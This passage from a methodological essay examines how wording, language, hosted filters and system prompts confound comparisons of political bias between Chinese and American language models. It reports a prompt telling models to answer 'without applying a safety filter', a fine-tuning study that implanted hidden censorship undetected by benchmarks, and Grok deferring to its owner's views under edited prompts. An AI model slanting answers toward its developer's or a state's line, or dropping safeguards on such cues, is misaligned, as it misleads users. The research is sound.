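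|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 56% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) | 61% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 71% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 (4 billion) | 55% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 (8 billion) | 59% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 65% | 64% |
| Qwen 3 (32 billion) | 67% | 69% |

Size matters much more here than the developer's country. The largest models of the two families differ by four percentage points on economic statements and one on social statements, but the largest and smallest Gemma models differ by about 20 points on both. A study that compared a small Chinese model with a large American one could report that Chinese models are more centrist, when the small model was only less responsive to the content.

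Within each model, the ranking of the personas mostly held. In every language, a model told to be a left-wing libertarian stayed closer to the libertarian left than to the authoritarian right. Debevc and colleagues do not report whether the ranking of the eight models held from one combination to the next, and a comparison between countries depends on that ranking.

The researchers also tested having models write an answer in English before choosing an option. With Qwen's reasoning mode on, scores were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than when the researchers read the probabilities directly, though only 12 prompts per model matched exactly. In a larger comparison, Qwen models were on average 0.33 points further left with reasoning on than off. The two modes also used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not explain the whole shift. Still, comparing Qwen in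 reasoning mode with a Gemma model that has no such mode would add this shift to the measured gap between countries of origin.

### When wording effects cancel and when they do not

All of these results describe how far a single model moves. For an origin gap, it matters more whether the models move together, since a shift common to all of them cancels out. When a wording affects one model more than another, statisticians call this an interaction between wording and model. In the following invented example, two models rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 to 10:

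| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| American model | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Chinese model | 4.6 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Gap (Chinese minus American) | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.0 |

A researcher who used only the first wording would report that the Chinese model is stricter about divorce, and one who used only the second would report the opposite. The second wording raises the American model's score by 1.0 point and the Chinese model's by 1.8, and the 0.8-point difference between these increases causes the entire reversal.

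The size of the problem depends on how closely the two models' reactions to wording match. If each model's score varies between wordings with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between the two models' scores is ρ, the gap between them varies with a standard deviation of

σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If σ is 0.6 points for both models, the gap between their scores does not vary at all when the scores are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), but varies by about 0.85 points, more than either score, when they are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). If a study publishes only σ for each model, readers cannot work out how much the gap varies.

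Real models do differ in how they react to question format. In February 2026, Libovický gave 143 items adapted from the World Values Survey to four small open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. He asked for either a number alone or step-by-step reasoning followed by a number, and he used both greedy decoding and sampling. To compare the models with people, he converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the squared differences from the human averages, so a lower score means closer agreement. By this measure, Americans differ from British people by 0.009 and from Chinese people by 0.043. The results below are for questions in English.

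| Reply and decoding | Llama 3: distance from Americans | Qwen 2.5: distance from Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Number only, greedy | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| Reasoning first, greedy | 0.088 | 0.199 |
| Number only, sampled | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Reasoning first, sampled | 0.059 | 0.062 |

With greedy decoding, the Chinese model is closer to Americans than the American model is when both answer with only a number, but much further away when both reason first. With sampling, the difference almost disappears. Libovický recommends that models reason first and that researchers take at least 100 samples, and with that method these two models are about equally close to Americans.

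The method can change which country a model seems to resemble. When Qwen gave only a number, its greedy answers were closer to those of Americans (0.082) than to those of Chinese people (0.107), but its sampled answers were closer to those of Chinese people (0.065 versus 0.074). A second measure, which compares the whole spread of answers instead of the averages, placed Qwen closer to Americans in both cases. These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

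In July 2026, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues published *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, which examined whether models answer opinion questions less consistently than factual ones when the prompt changes. They gave models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families three tests with correct answers and three sets of opinion items, including the Political Compass Test and items from the World Values Survey. They changed each prompt in seven ways and measured consistency, the share of versions in which the model gave its most common answer to that item.

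| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout and punctuation | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The figures for option order need caution because 0.485 is surprisingly low for factual questions. A model that has learned a fact should choose the correct answer in any position. Kamal and colleagues explain that they converted substituted labels back to their original meanings, but they are less clear about how they compared answers after shuffling the options. If they compared letters instead of contents, a model that gave the same answer each time would have looked inconsistent. The main finding holds when option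 order is excluded, with averages of 0.910 for factual questions and 0.863 for opinions.

They also found a strong statistical interaction between the model and the kind of change. Qwen was generally more stable than the other three families when the order of options changed. If that holds for the content of answers as well as their letters, an order effect would shift the American models more than the Chinese one, so it would not cancel out when the two groups are compared.

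Debevc and colleagues also found that at low sampling temperatures, which make a model's choices more predictable, Qwen's answers became much more sensitive to the prompt, while Gemma's changed little. Researchers often choose greedy decoding, the extreme case of low temperature, because it gives the same output every time, but that repeatability can hide how much a small change of wording would have altered the result.

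Their strongest example of uneven reactions is a note telling models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote an answer first, the note moved all 12 combinations of model and reasoning mode towards the authoritarian end, by between 0.59 and 3.12 points. On average, agreement that a one-party state has an efficiency advantage rose by 1.22 steps on the four-step scale. The note changes the task more than an ordinary paraphrase would, so it illustrates what a careless instruction can do but probably overstates the effect of harmless rewording.

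### Averaging and relative profiles

There is a reasonable case for still using surveys. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that a fixed-choice test misses much of what a model would express in its own words, but defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for large comparisons. It also cites earlier research in which models leaned in the same direction on several political questionnaires. That agreement is better evidence that most models lean left than it is of the distance between two countries' models, since two models can both lean left on every test while which one is further left varies between tests.

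Averaging over many versions of each question deals with much of the remaining problem. Johnson's World Values Benchmark uses a set of paraphrases for each survey question and corrects for a model's preference for particular answers. She reports that sets of prompts gave more reliable results than single prompts, although she tested the method on PaLM, a Google model from 2022.

If the gap between two models varies between wordings with a standard deviation of *s*, averaging over *K* independently chosen wordings reduces the standard error to *s*/√*K*. In the earlier example, where *s* is 0.85 points, the standard error is 0.85 with one wording and 0.17 with 25. Asking each item 20 times in a single wording, as Haslett and colleagues did, does not reduce this error.

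The formula assumes that the wordings are a fair sample of the reasonable ones. If all 25 require a bare number, their average still contains whatever error that requirement causes. Averaging can also hide a model's failure to respond to the content of the questions. The smallest Gemma model fails in this way, and its average places it in the political centre.

Another remedy is to use relative profiles, which are made by subtracting each model's average rating from all its answers. Like the rescaling that Haslett and colleagues used, this removes a general tendency to rate high. But it also removes a real difference if one country's models are stricter about everything.

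When some scales run in opposite directions, the researcher has to subtract the model's average answer before recoding the reversed items. Suppose that a model adds one point to every number it gives, and that half the items are reversed. Recoding first makes the error +1 on half of the items and −1 on the other half. These errors cancel in the model's average, so subtracting that average leaves the error in every item. The items also need to use scales of the same length.

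Profiles do not remove a wording effect that differs from item to item, and Röttger and colleagues found many such effects. Across their ten paraphrases, Mistral 7B switched between agreement and disagreement on 14 of the 62 statements, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. A study can check for this by giving every model the same set of wordings and reporting the gap between models for each wording and item. If the gap keeps its sign across nearly all wordings and items, wording is unlikely to explain it.

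## The language in which the question is put

Translating a question changes every word in it, so translation can change the answer more than a paraphrase does. Language was among the strongest influences in the political test by Debevc and colleagues, and it causes the error *L* in the formula for the observed score.

### Four ways that language changes an answer

A model may answer differently in Chinese and in English for at least four reasons:

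- Training text. A model's answers in a language tend to draw most heavily on its training text in that language. If most Chinese text about a leader is flattering and most English text is critical, the same model may praise the leader in Chinese and criticise him in English.
- Refusal training. Developers teach a model to decline certain requests by training it on examples. A habit that it learns from examples in one language may be weaker or absent in another.
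- Competence. Models make more mistakes in languages that they have seen less of, so a wrong figure for income inequality in China may be just an error.
- Translation. A translated item may ask something slightly different. The usual Chinese word for "propaganda", *xuanchuan*, also means publicity, so a question about whether governments should use it sounds milder in Chinese than in English.

A researcher can partly separate these causes by looking at what else changes. Weak competence in a language should also produce mistakes on unrelated subjects such as chemistry, and they should favour neither government. Slanted training text should push answers in one direction, mainly on the subjects it covers. Refusal training changes whether the model answers at all. A faulty translation affects particular items, often in every model, and a second translator may be able to spot it.

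### Asking both groups in both languages

If a study questions Chinese models in Chinese and American models in English, as most of their home users would, the two groups differ in both origin and language. The results describe the answers those users read, but they cannot show that the models' origin causes the difference.

The remedy is a crossed design, in which both groups answer in both languages. In this invented example, the score measures how favourably the models describe the Chinese government, from 0 to 100:

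| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 50 | 70 |
| American models | 40 | 55 |

These four averages give three effects:

- The origin effect is the average gap between the two groups within a language. The gap is 10 points in English and 15 in Chinese, so the origin effect is 12.5.
- The language effect is the average change from English to Chinese within a group. The Chinese models rise by 20 points and the American ones by 15, so the language effect is 17.5.
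- The interaction is the difference between those two rises, 20 − 15 = 5. It measures how much more strongly the Chinese models react to the change of language.

A researcher who questioned each group only in its home language would report a gap of 70 − 40 = 30 points. That gap always equals the origin effect plus the language effect, here 12.5 + 17.5, but the researcher could not tell from the data how much each contributed. The same gap would appear if both groups scored 40 in English and 70 in Chinese, with no origin effect. Swapping the languages would give 50 − 55 = −5, and the American models would look more favourable to Beijing than the Chinese ones.

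Questioning every model in English also removes the confound, but it measures the gap only in English. If the gap varies greatly with the language of the questions, researchers should report it separately for each language.

The crossed design does not show why language matters. It also does not correct for differences in language competence, so if the American models are worse at Chinese than the Chinese models are, that difference affects the gap measured in Chinese. Questions about unrelated subjects help because a shift that also appears in answers about chemistry or British politics probably has little to do with how a model treats China.

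### An early test with 533 questions

Zhou and Zhang (2023), in *Red AI?*, put 533 political questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in English and in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. They based the questions on official documents in which the American and Chinese governments criticise each other. To measure ordinary errors, they added 184 questions about natural science.

The model's answers in the two languages agreed on 85.3% of the science questions, about 83% of the questions about the United States and 72.6% of those about China. Ordinary errors alone can therefore make nearly 15% of answers disagree. The disagreement rate was only about 2 percentage points higher than that for the American questions, but about 13 points higher for the Chinese ones.

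In 58 of the 73 inconsistent pairs about China, the answer in Chinese presented the country more favourably than the answer in English. The English answer favoured the United States in only 22 of the 45 inconsistent pairs about that country. Most of the disagreements about China concerned facts. For example, the model stated in Chinese that children with rural household registration have equal rights to attend urban public schools, but stated in English that the registration system excludes them. In 13 pairs, the model avoided answering in Chinese.

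Zhou and Zhang also scored the tone of each answer from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive):

| Subject of the question | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the United States | −0.33 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Problems in China | −0.56 | −0.16 | +0.40 |

They conclude that the model was more lenient towards "its own" country in each language. The figures also fit a simpler description, which is that switching to Chinese made the answers about China much milder and left those about the United States almost unchanged. Weak competence in Chinese does not easily explain this difference, because it should have affected the answers about both countries.

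### State media in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the text that models learn from. They began with two collections that the Chinese state had scripted or curated: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

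They then searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset built from web pages, for long shared sequences of words. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

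Companies do not reveal exactly what they train commercial models on. Waight and colleagues therefore gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the state collections. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This suggests the models had seen the state text in training.

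A model could contain such text without it affecting the model's answers, so the researchers ran a training experiment. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and trained it further on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One version was trained on news scripted by the government, another on other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and a third on general web text. The researchers then gave every version the same English training in following instructions. GPT-4o judged whether each new version described the Chinese government more favourably than the original did.

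The version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text made the model's answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

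The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not how much state media has changed the answers of commercial models. Text used late in training probably influences a model more than earlier text, and in this experiment the Chinese documents came last. General web text also raised favourability, so scripted news is unlikely to account for the whole difference between languages.

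Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated each pair of answers into one language to hide the original language, and nine research assistants chose the answer that was more favourable to the subject of the question. For GPT-3.5, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time when the question was about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was about other subjects.

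The researchers then used model judges to test more models:

| American model | Share of pairs about China in which the Chinese answer was more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Questions about the United Kingdom and the United States showed no clear pattern, which again counts against weak competence as the main explanation. The shift towards China also appeared when the researchers used questions from real people about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

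American models also become more favourable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese. Comparing a Chinese model questioned in Chinese with an American model questioned in English would add this shift to the difference due to the models' origin. The percentages cannot be used to work out how much it would add, because they measure how often one answer was more favourable than the other, not by how much.

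The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models answered questions about the country more favourably in its own language than in English. This is only a correlation, and they acknowledge that the results of each of their studies have other possible explanations.

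Companies have largely retired the models in the paper, the team explained in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority). Team member Solomon Messing reports that every newer model they tested still answers more favourably in Chinese. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89.

### Censored text and Chinese script

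State media adds favourable text to the training data, while censorship removes critical text. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" for the effect on a model of learning from text that remains after deletions, alterations and self-censorship. They built a classifier that distinguishes such text from other Chinese text with 91% accuracy. They used it to test popular models and found evidence of censorship bias in all of them.

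Their work shows that "Chinese text" is too broad a category, because two models fluent in Chinese can have learned it from different sources. The classifier is better for detecting a bias than for ranking models by how biased they are, since its errors, like a refusal detector's, make true differences between models look smaller.

Researchers can also vary the source by changing the script, since mainland China uses simplified characters while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. Asking in traditional characters is a useful extra condition, but the training experiment by Waight and colleagues suggests that it would only partly avoid the influence of mainland media. Training on scripted news also made the model's answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese more favourable to the Chinese government, with a smaller effect in Korean. These languages share some of their tokens with simplified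 Chinese.

### Refusals by identical weights

Frank's tests of open-weight models isolate the effect of language better than tests of apps can, because the same downloaded weights answer in both languages. A model judge scored how closely the Chinese answers followed the government's narrative, from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points).

| Model (developer) | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese | Slant of the Chinese answers |
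|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 (Zhipu) | 0% | 18.8% | 3.75 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | 0% | 18.8% | 1.08 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 0% | 18.8% | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 0% | 12.5% | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 12.5% | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 6.2% | 6.2% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3.5, two sizes (Alibaba) | 0% | 0% | 5.00 |

GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. Ignorance does not explain these refusals, because the model could describe the same events accurately in English.

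However, refusals by Microsoft's Phi-4 rose by exactly the same amount. If a rise in refusals showed alignment with the Chinese government, Frank's figures would make Phi-4 as aligned as GLM-Z1. Their answers differ much more, with slant scores of 1.83 for Phi-4 and 3.75 for GLM-Z1. GLM-4 has the same developer and the same rise in refusals as GLM-Z1, but its answers were almost neutral. Refusals by the seven Chinese models rose by about nine percentage points on average, half as much as those by Phi-4, the American model.

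The samples are very small. The Chinese set has 16 questions, so the 18.8% refusal rate is three refusals, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 46%. Frank's counts also vary. Elsewhere he lists four refusals each for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4, while his human coders found no refusals in Chinese by Phi-4-mini, which is probably the same Microsoft model. The equal rise is therefore an imprecise estimate of a language shift, but it is still a reason not to read too much into one.

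The Chinese questions were also harsher. All of them were accusatory or provocative, while half of the English ones were neutral or merely pointed. This cannot explain the rise in refusals for models that refused nothing in English, because they had also answered the harsh English questions. It could explain the rise for Qwen3-8B. If its four English refusals were all to the 16 harsh questions, its refusal rate on those was 25%, the same as in Chinese.

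Frank argues that Phi-4 reacts to provocative wording, whereas Chinese models refuse even neutral questions about certain subjects. This difference would help distinguish general caution from political censorship, but the Chinese-language question set has no neutral questions to test it with.

### Gaps that remain within one language

A model's origin can still affect its answers when the language is held constant. Waight and colleagues also compared the answers that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o gave in Chinese, and a model judge rated DeepSeek's as more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts. The language of the question cannot explain this gap, because it was the same for both models.

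Messing similarly compared nine newer models, ranking them separately in English and Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. In English, it used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

These results are better evidence of an origin gap than any comparison of Chinese answers with English ones. But they cover only one Chinese developer, and they rank the models without measuring how far apart they are.

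### Does a local language bring answers closer to local people?

A model that describes the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese has not necessarily moved closer to the values of Chinese people. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues tested the effect of language on values directly in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026). They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to three American models and one Chinese model in seven languages, and compared the answers with those of people interviewed in the same language.

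All the figures below use a scale from 0 to 1. A positive figure in the last two columns means the model's answers were closer to the human respondents' answers than when it was asked in English with no country mentioned.

| Model | Change in answers when only the language changed | Movement towards respondents: language only | Movement towards respondents: predicting a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
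| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 | −0.005 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 | −0.010 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 | +0.012 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 | −0.034 | +0.034 |

Changing the language of the questions noticeably changed the models' answers but brought them almost no closer to those of people who speak that language. Only Gemini's answers moved closer to the respondents', and only slightly, while Qwen's moved further away. Asking the models to predict how someone from a named country would answer produced a closer match.

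Some of the movement may be noise. The study has 21,008 answers, one per question for each model, prompt type and combination of language and country, so the effect of language is mixed with ordinary variation between runs. The figures are also averages over all seven languages, and Chinese alone might behave differently.

Language also affected which questions the models answered. Claude's few refusals were mostly in Arabic, and Gemini refused most often in Arabic when the prompt mentioned a country. A comparison between languages can therefore include different questions in each language, even for a single model.

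In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) studied JEV, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. They gave it 24 questions about cultural values, in both English and Arabic, with matching Saudi and American personas. They repeated each question 30 times and compared the results with published scores for the two countries.

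Changing the persona from American to Saudi reproduced 87% of the published difference between the countries when JEV was asked in English, but only 62% in Arabic. JEV gave almost identical answers on repeated runs, so random variation does not explain the smaller shift in Arabic. Without a persona, JEV answered more like its American personas than its Saudi ones in both languages.

Asseri and Asseri also mixed the languages within a prompt, for example by putting the persona instructions in English and the survey question in Arabic. Whether the national difference shrank depended mainly on the language of the survey question. JEV may be less competent in Arabic, since TypeSafe trained it mainly on English, or the translation may have changed the questions. Either way, a researcher who used only Arabic would have found the Saudi and American personas more alike than one who used only English.

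## System prompts and hosted filters against the model's own weights

Two models asked the same question in the same language can still receive different text, because most researchers reach a model through software the provider has built around it. That software causes the error *H* in the formula for the observed score.

### One question through a service

Suppose someone types "Is Taiwan a country?" into a chatbot app. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the parts of a typical service. The question passes through them in roughly this order, although not every service has every part:

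1. The app adds material to the question, such as earlier messages, stored facts about the user or the results of a web search.
2. An input filter scans the text. If it flags something, the user gets an error or a stock reply, and the model never receives the question.
3. The service places its system prompt before the user's message.
4. The model writes a reply.
5. An output filter scans the reply and may cut it off or replace it.

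According to Lin, DeepSeek's official app has filters that monitor both questions and replies and interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Taiwan's status.

Only the fourth step uses the model's weights. Removing the filters would not reveal a neutral model because, as Lin points out, developers teach a model to refuse by changing the same weights that hold its knowledge. A refusal learned in training is therefore part of the model, while a provider can switch off a filter without retraining. If a company keeps its weights private, outsiders usually cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the weights or from a filter.

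### Four ways to reach a model

| Route | What may stand between the researcher and the weights |
|---|---|
| Consumer app | Web search, stored facts about the user, the provider's system prompt, input and output filters |
| Developer's API | The provider's filters; the researcher usually writes the system prompt |
| Third-party host | The host's own settings and filters, and sometimes the developer's filters too |
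| Local copy | The default text and decoding settings that come with the model, which the researcher can inspect and change |

A "third-party host" may run open weights on its own computers or relay each request to the developer or another host. Pan and Xu used only APIs, while Noels and colleagues also compared an app with an API.

### Refused on one route, answered on another

The clearest evidence that the route matters comes from a test unrelated to politics. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked each of 20 models 2,967 questions about company reports. A typical question asked for a company's revenue, and a search program attached passages from the company's annual report.

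Some Chinese services rejected requests because of a phrase in those passages. DeepSeek's API blocked the same five questions for all three DeepSeek models, all about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Zhipu's API rejected questions about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. Moonshot's API refused 20 questions to its model Kimi K2.6, including six about Nintendo, whose report contains nothing politically sensitive.

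Spörer then sent the same 20 requests through NanoGPT, a relay he says reaches the same Moonshot backend, and Kimi answered all of them. The refusals therefore almost certainly came from the service, not the weights.

The route also changed the national comparison. The eight Chinese models left 18 of 23,736 questions unanswered, or 0.08%, while the 12 American and French models answered every question. That total uses Kimi's answers through the relay. Counting its refusals through Moonshot's API instead raises the total to 38, or 0.16%, which roughly doubles the gap. Three of the other Chinese models refused nothing, but Spörer reached them only through relays, and he warns that their developers' own APIs might have blocked some questions.

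These blocks are not evidence of the models' values. If a filter rejects a question about revenue because the attached page quotes Xi, the rejection does not show how the model would describe Xi.

Filters can distort a comparison of values by removing selected answers. Suppose that a Chinese and an American company offer identical weights, and that the model rates the Chinese government's record on ten subjects. It gives 6 out of 10 on seven of them and 2 out of 10 on the three most sensitive, an average of 4.8. If the Chinese service blocks the three sensitive questions and the researcher drops them from its results, its average rises to 6.0. The researcher would then report a gap of 1.2 points between two copies of the same model.

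A study that questions Chinese models through filtered apps and American ones through bare APIs confounds the effects of the filters with differences in the models' weights. The reverse error can also occur, since American services such as Gemini have filters too.

### What remains in DeepSeek's weights

Open weights let researchers run a model outside its developer's hosted service and check how much restriction remains. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek's R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before answering. On many questions about China, R1 skipped the reasoning and either refused or gave a stock answer that praised China. *R1dacted* reports that this also happens in privately run copies, so DeepSeek's servers cannot be the only cause.

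They assembled a set of questions that trigger this behaviour in four steps:

1. They collected 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, using an archive kept by the media organisation China Digital Times. From this material they drew up 96 categories of sensitive subjects.
2. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions on these subjects and searched posts on Twitter and Reddit for many more.
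3. They removed any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe or harmful. An older set of 1,156 prompts about China had shown why this was necessary. OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of them, because many were harmful requests that happened to mention China.
4. They put the remaining questions to R1 and kept only the ones it censored.

This left about 10,030 prompts in English. R1 gave a stock answer to 97.3% of them and refused only 2.7%.

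The third and fourth steps also predetermine the result of any comparison between R1 and the three American models used for screening. R1's censorship rate on these prompts is 100% because the researchers discarded all the others, and the American models' rate should be close to zero for the same reason. The set can therefore be used to identify what R1 censors, but not to measure how much more it censors than American models do.

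A second set of questions gives a better idea of R1's own censorship rate, because Naseh and colleagues did not select them based on R1's responses. They generated 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was about 67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward. The researchers still chose these subjects for their sensitivity in China, so the rates do not describe R1's answers to political questions in general.

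The researchers also gave the 10,030 prompts to other models:

| Model | Route | Censored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights | 100%, by selection |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's Azure cloud | 13.4% (12.92% stock answers, 0.48% refusals) |
| Six smaller models derived from R1 | Open weights | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| QwQ-32B (Alibaba) | Open weights | 0.13%, counting only clear refusals |

V3's much lower rate shows that two models from one company can behave very differently, but the table exaggerates the difference. If two models each censored a random half of a set of questions, testing both on only the questions the first one censored would give rates of 100% and 50%. Naseh and colleagues also identified censorship in R1 partly by its missing reasoning, a criterion that cannot be applied to V3 because V3 does not normally write out its reasoning. Still, R1's high rates on the second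 set suggest that selection does not explain the whole difference.

Selection also affects the researchers' comparison of languages. R1 censored 99.57% of the prompts in Chinese translation, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. English has the highest rate only because the researchers chose the prompts based on R1's answers in English.

DeepSeek made the six smaller models by distillation, training existing Qwen and Llama models on examples that R1 had produced. They carry R1's name but have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, while R1 has 671 billion, far too many for an ordinary computer. A researcher who compares "R1" in the app with "R1" on a laptop is therefore probably comparing two different models, and could wrongly attribute the whole difference in their answers to the app's filters.

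The low rates do not show that these models are neutral either. One of them, "DeepSeek-R1-7B", gave mostly state-aligned answers in Chinese in Frank's tests. Naseh and colleagues asked in English and looked for stock answers and refusals, which are narrower categories than state-aligned answers.

In another experiment, they measured how little training it takes to put a restriction into the weights. They added censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. With 30 such answers, the model gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and it also began censoring other sensitive subjects. Its scores on three reasoning benchmarks hardly changed, so ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the restriction.

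A restriction trained into a model's weights goes wherever the weights go, whereas a filter affects only the provider's own service. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* makes this distinction and finds that Chinese models refuse otherwise identical requests more often when the activity is set in China than when it is set in a foreign or fictional country. The same gap appeared among open-weight models, which suggests that filters are not the whole explanation, although the experiments could not separate the effects of filters from those of the weights.

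A hosted service can add restrictions to a model. The local copy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts, but Naseh and colleagues found the official web version significantly stricter. They give no refusal rate for it, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Server errors in a test about Taiwan

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models in February 2026 with ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, asked in traditional Chinese and in English. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China (Taiwan) without using Beijing's slogans or evading the question. A neutral summary of the dispute could therefore fail, so a low score does not necessarily mean the answers were state-aligned. American models also failed some questions. Grok 3, for example,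 passed five in Chinese and six in English.

Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none of the questions in either language, but the benchmark counts both state-aligned answers and rejected requests as failures. Some of the model's answers called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China". Several other questions, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?", returned only an HTTP 400 error, a general code for a rejected request. The state-aligned answers may come from the weights, but Ko attributes the errors to a filter that blocked the questions before they reached the model.

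Ko reached every model through OpenRouter, a third-party relay that passes requests to various providers and may apply filters of its own. A local copy of a model might also differ from the hosted one in numerical precision, system prompt or version. Ko therefore acknowledges that the test may not fully separate restrictions in the weights from restrictions in the service.

Spörer also accessed Qwen3-Max through OpenRouter and recorded no refusals, even though his questions came with the same passages that had triggered DeepSeek's filter. Alibaba's filter may cover questions about Taiwan but not a quoted speech by Xi, or OpenRouter may have used a different provider. Either way, researchers cannot assume that a relay removes the developer's filters or that it leaves them in place.

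The same uncertainty weakens one of Ko's more striking conclusions. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, and Ko suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that its developer may have tuned it to influence foreign readers. Requests that went to different providers could account for some of the four-question difference.

### Default instructions and personas

A filter blocks or replaces an answer, but a system prompt can change what the answer says. Even a model run locally may have a system prompt. Open models come with a chat template, a short piece of code that arranges messages in the format the model learned in training. Some templates insert a default system prompt if the researcher doesn't supply one, such as a sentence giving the model's name and developer. Researchers who think they tested a model without instructions may have told it that a Chinese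 or an American company made it.

A case from the American company xAI suggests that this information can matter. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of a problem with its chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, then searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis. A local model without web search could not have looked up Musk's views, but it might still draw on what it had learned about its developer.

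The large persona effects that Debevc and colleagues found may also depend on whether the model runs in an app or as a local copy. In an app, the persona is part of a user's message and follows the provider's hidden instructions, while in a local copy it may replace the default system prompt. A study that tests Chinese models one way and American models the other therefore gives them different instructions, even if the persona is the same.

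### How xAI's edits changed Grok's answers

xAI's changes to Grok show how far a provider can shift political answers by editing its system prompt. The company began publishing these prompts after an unauthorised change, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a politically incorrect chatbot* (2025). xAI lists them on the code-sharing site GitHub as the prompts for its chat assistant and for the Grok account on the social network X.

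Several of the edits concerned politics or the media. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 an employee told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation, and that xAI withdrew the instruction when users noticed it. In July, the company told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

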